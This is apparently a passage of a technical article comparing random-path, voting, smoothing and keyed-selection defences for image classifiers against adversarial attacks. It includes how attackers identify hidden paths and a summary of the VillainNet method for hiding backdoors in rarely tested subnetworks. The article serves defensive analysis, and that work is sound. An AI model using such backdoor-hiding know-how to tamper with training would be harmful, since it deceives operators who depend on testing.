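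Determinism also makes some other tests practical. Lucas and colleagues propose comparing PGD with a grid search, which doesn't use gradients. They let an image change in only one to six directions, divide the resulting small region into a grid and classify every grid point. Then they run PGD in the same region. If the grid search finds damaging perturbations that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

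They tried this on an undefended network and on one with a deterministic defence already known to mask gradients. The percentages are out of all the vulnerable images that at least one method found.

| Network | Grid | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Defended | 95% | 63% | 91% |

With nine divisions in each of six dimensions, the grid has up to 531,441 points per image. For a random-path network, the tester would have to classify each point on many paths to estimate how often that point fools the network, which could multiply the work by a hundred or more.

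### Voting over several paths

Voting across paths helps when most of them give the right label. Suppose the software draws 11 new paths for each query and returns the majority label, and that all the fooled paths give the same wrong label. The table compares how often the attacker succeeds at least once against this vote, against a single random path, and against a vote over every path in the network.

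| Share of paths fooled | One new path, one attempt | One new path, ten attempts | Vote of 11 new paths, one attempt | Vote of 11 new paths, ten attempts | Vote of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 89% | 1% | 11% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 99% | 25% | 94% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | over 99.9% | 75% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Voting makes the network more predictable, which helps the defender if the perturbation fools fewer than half the paths and the attacker if it fools more. Drawing new paths for each vote slows an attacker who keeps trying, but doesn't stop them. Even if the perturbation fools only 20% of the paths, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Using the same paths for every vote makes retrying useless, but the attacker then knows which paths to target.

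Ahmadi and colleagues prove that a fixed vote can be safe even against an attacker who knows the voters. For each image, let $e(x)$ be the share of draws that the best allowed perturbation fools. Choose a margin $\eta$ below 1/2 and a small failure probability $\kappa$, and draw

$$t = \frac{100}{\eta^2}\,\log\frac{|A|}{\kappa}$$

voters in advance, where $|A|$ is the number of perturbations available to the attacker. With probability at least $1-\kappa$, the share of images on which any allowed perturbation fools the vote is then at most

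$$\kappa + \Pr\big[e(x) \ge \tfrac12 - \eta\big]$$

The share of $t$ random voters that a single perturbation fools is usually close to the share it fools among all possible voters, and the chance of a gap larger than $\eta$ shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. The attacker can choose from $|A|$ perturbations, so the proof adds up the chances of a large gap for all of them. Because each chance shrinks exponentially, $t$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $|A|$ to keep the sum small. The result then holds for every perturbation, including one chosen with full knowledge of the voters.

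The theorem doesn't guarantee that the vote will be as accurate as the random classifier. Suppose the random classifier's expected error under attack is 20% and $\eta$ is 0.1. Half the images could each have $e(x)$ = 40%, and the guarantee would then allow the vote an error of just over 50%.

The number of voters is also impractical. A CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 has $17^{3072}$ possible perturbations, so with $\eta$ = 0.1 and $\kappa$ = 0.01 the formula requires about 87 million voters, 166 times the number of paths in the 19-layer network with two copies per layer. The theorem shows that a defence doesn't need new randomness in principle, but it is little guide to how a vote of 11 would perform. The fixed vote that Ahmadi's group tested used about a third as much computation per query as the vote over 30 fresh draws, but it required training and storing 11 networks.

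### Why smoothing has a guarantee and path voting doesn't

Randomised smoothing is also a vote, but its voters are noisy copies of the image instead of different paths:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr\big[f(x+\nu) = k\big], \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $\nu$ is the noise. If the attacker moves the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The share of copies with the correct label can therefore fall by at most

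$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ = 0.5 and a perturbation of length 0.5, this limit is 38 percentage points. If 90% of the noisy copies of the clean image get the correct label, at least 52% still do after any such perturbation, so the vote can't change. Ahmadi and colleagues use the same overlap to show that training on noisy copies of clean images also limits the error on attacked ones.

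Voting over paths has no such guarantee. The network draws its paths independently of the image, so perturbing the image doesn't change the set of paths that vote, but it may change every path's prediction. Random selection alone doesn't prevent a small perturbation from making all of them misclassify the image.

In practice, the software estimates the smoothed label from a sample of noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds if the operator always uses the same noise and the attacker knows it, because the attacker can then tailor a perturbation to that sample. Yet their PGD attack was about equally successful against fixed and fresh noise once the vote included at least five copies. They also found almost no difference between fixed and fresh noise for a defence that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model. In both cases,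 most of the measured robustness seems to come from the voting or the refining, and a defence that uses a single fixed path has neither.

### What averaging costs

Averaging $m$ independent outputs divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four runs and cutting it to a tenth takes 100.

In *A Constrained Kuramoto Gradient-Flow System Can Perform High-Accuracy Finite-Time Inference*, Cheng and Lin (2026) simulated 74 coupled oscillators that classify handwritten digits, and added thermal noise during inference. At the highest noise level, one version was right 67.1% of the time in a single run and 88.9% when they averaged ten runs. A better-trained version improved from 82.2% to 96.1%. Without noise, the two versions scored 89.1% and 96.7%, so averaging recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

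The experiment had no attacker, so it shows only that averaging removes random variation. Cheng and Lin averaged the output scores before choosing a label, which keeps confidence information that a vote among the paths' labels would discard. This helps on clean images, but under attack one path that gives a wrong label a very high score can decide the result.

*DiffBreak* proposes a majority vote over several purified copies of each image and reports a partial but meaningful gain in robustness. It then defeats the vote with a perturbation adapted from a method for attacking deepfake watermarks. Voting removed the risk from unlucky draws but couldn't protect against a perturbation that works on most of the copies.

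### Changing the path at intervals or by a secret key

An operator could keep one path for an hour or a day and then draw another. The same image would get the same label until the next change, so an attacker would get only one useful attempt per interval with each image. If a perturbation fools 20% of the paths, the attacker would need five intervals on average, which is five days if the path changes daily, compared with five queries if it changes with every query.

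Yuezhang and Wei provide some evidence from diffusion purification. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 23.7% when perturbations were made and tested under the same fixed noise setting, and 77.4% when they were tested under a different one. An attack prepared before a change of setting would therefore mostly fail afterwards. Paths that share layers probably have more weaknesses in common, so switching between them would help less.

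An attacker can work out which path is in use between changes. Identifying one of 524,288 paths takes 19 bits of information, and one label out of ten classes carries at most 3.3 bits. In theory, an attacker who has all the weights could therefore identify the path with six well-chosen queries. In practice it would take more, because the paths agree on most images. Once the attacker knows the path, they can attack it like an ordinary white-box model until the next change. The operator should therefore change the path after a set number of queries rather than a set time, since a busy service may answer thousands of queries in a minute.

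The operator could also have the software choose the path by computing a cryptographic hash of a secret key and the image's pixel values. Identical images would then always get the same label, and the operator could reproduce any answer later.

But a cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel value changes by one step. A CIFAR-10 image has thousands of such near-identical versions, and each gives the attacker another chance at a vulnerable path. Submitting these versions therefore works almost as well as resubmitting one image against random paths, even though an identical image always gets the same answer. If the key leaks, the attacker can also search offline for a version that takes a vulnerable path. Calculating the hash from a blurred, coarsely rounded copy would give most near-identical images the same path, but it would also give the attacker a stable target to probe. The path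 selection experiments discussed so far don't test keyed selection, so how well it works is an open question.

Operators who need only an audit trail can simply record the random seed with each answer, so that investigators can reproduce any decision. The system remains random, so a customer who submits the same document twice may still get two different answers.

### A backdoor in a few paths

Keeping many paths in service creates another risk, because a tester may never run the faulty one. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) show that an attacker who can tamper with training can exploit this. They study SuperNets, networks that contain up to $10^{19}$ subnetworks with shared weights. The software chooses a subnetwork to suit the conditions. For example, a car might use a slow, accurate one in a storm and a faster one in clear weather.

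A backdoor makes a network give a label the attacker chose whenever a trigger, such as a small black square, appears in the image. Because the subnetworks share weights, a backdoor would seem hard to hide. When Oygenblik's group poisoned 10% of the training images of German traffic signs in the usual way, the trigger worked in almost every subnetwork, so testing any one of them would have exposed it. Training only the target subnetwork on the poisoned images still spread the backdoor to many others.

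The method trains the target subnetwork to obey the trigger while training other subnetworks to label the triggered images correctly. Training puts more emphasis on correct answers from subnetworks further from the target, with distance measured by structure, amount of computation or number of shared weights. In the traffic-sign example, the trigger worked over 90% of the time in the target and at about the rate of chance in other subnetworks, while accuracy on clean images stayed near 96%.

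A defender would have to sample 66 subnetworks on average to find the backdoor, and up to 250 for the most narrowly targeted attacks. If one subnetwork in 250 is affected, the defender needs to sample about 750 at random for a 95% chance of finding an affected one.

SuperNets choose subnetworks according to operating conditions, so an attacker can arrange for the trigger to appear when an affected subnetwork is running. Random selection prevents this, but the attacker can still show the trigger repeatedly. If one path in 250 is affected, the chance of selecting it at least once in 250 attempts is 63%. An operator who deploys a single fixed path needs to test only that path. Taking a vote among several paths would also help, since a rare affected path would almost always be outvoted.

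The attack hasn't been shown on networks built for random-path defence. Someone who can alter the training data can put a backdoor in a single-path network too. The extra risk with a multi-path network is that the backdoor is harder to find, which matters most to operators who download a trained network from someone else.

### Which deployment suits which use

The table compares the options for a white-box attacker who knows the method but not any future draw or secret key.

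| Deployment | What the attacker faces | Same image, same label? | Memory | Computation per query | Ease of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New path for every query | A hidden path, with a new chance on each attempt | No | All copies | One path | Hard |
| One fixed path | A known target | Yes | One path | One path | Easy |
| Path changed at intervals | A hidden target that stays the same until the next change | Until the next change | All copies, though unused ones can stay on disk | One path | Hard, because attacks can learn from earlier answers |
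| Path set by a secret key | A hidden path, with a new chance for each altered image | Yes, if the image is identical | All copies | One path and a hash | Hard |
| Vote over a fixed set of $m$ paths | A known target made of $m$ paths | Yes | Up to $m$ paths | $m$ paths | Fairly easy if $m$ is small |

Storing all copies takes from about 3% more memory than the original weights, for the masks of Fu's group, to 30 times the memory of the original weights, for the largest switching network. Drawing a new path for every query can also cause delays that the table doesn't show. Servers usually save time by processing many images together with the same weights, and they lose some of that saving if every image needs a different path.

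A fixed path or a fixed vote is the better choice for upload filters, spam filters and malware scanners, because an attacker can easily make repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed. Choosing a new path for every query would make sense only if the operator could strictly limit attempts, or if almost no perturbations fooled even a small share of the paths.

Random paths suit a checkpoint where each person gets one attempt and a failure has consequences. They may also suit systems that combine many readings over time, such as the road-sign camera, if those systems decide by majority. Sharad and colleagues also suggest using them where the attacker must create the perturbation in real time. The extra attack time could then be an obstacle if the deadline is tight.

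Decisions about loans, benefits or medical treatment need a fixed path or a vote over a fixed set of paths, because the same person should get the same answer. The vote is worth the extra computation if the paths often disagree on clean images. A hospital that classifies a few hundred scans a day can run the model ten times per scan more easily than a video service can.

If the model runs on a phone that the attacker owns, hiding the random choice of path is probably pointless. The attacker may be able to read the random numbers or replace the code that generates them, and can repeat the query without anyone noticing. A fixed network with strong adversarial training is safer in this case. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers has more options, including a single path from Ensemble-in-One, which is trained to resist transfer attacks. Changing the path at intervals could add some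 protection if the company also limits queries, but it should first check that each path resists attacks made on the others.
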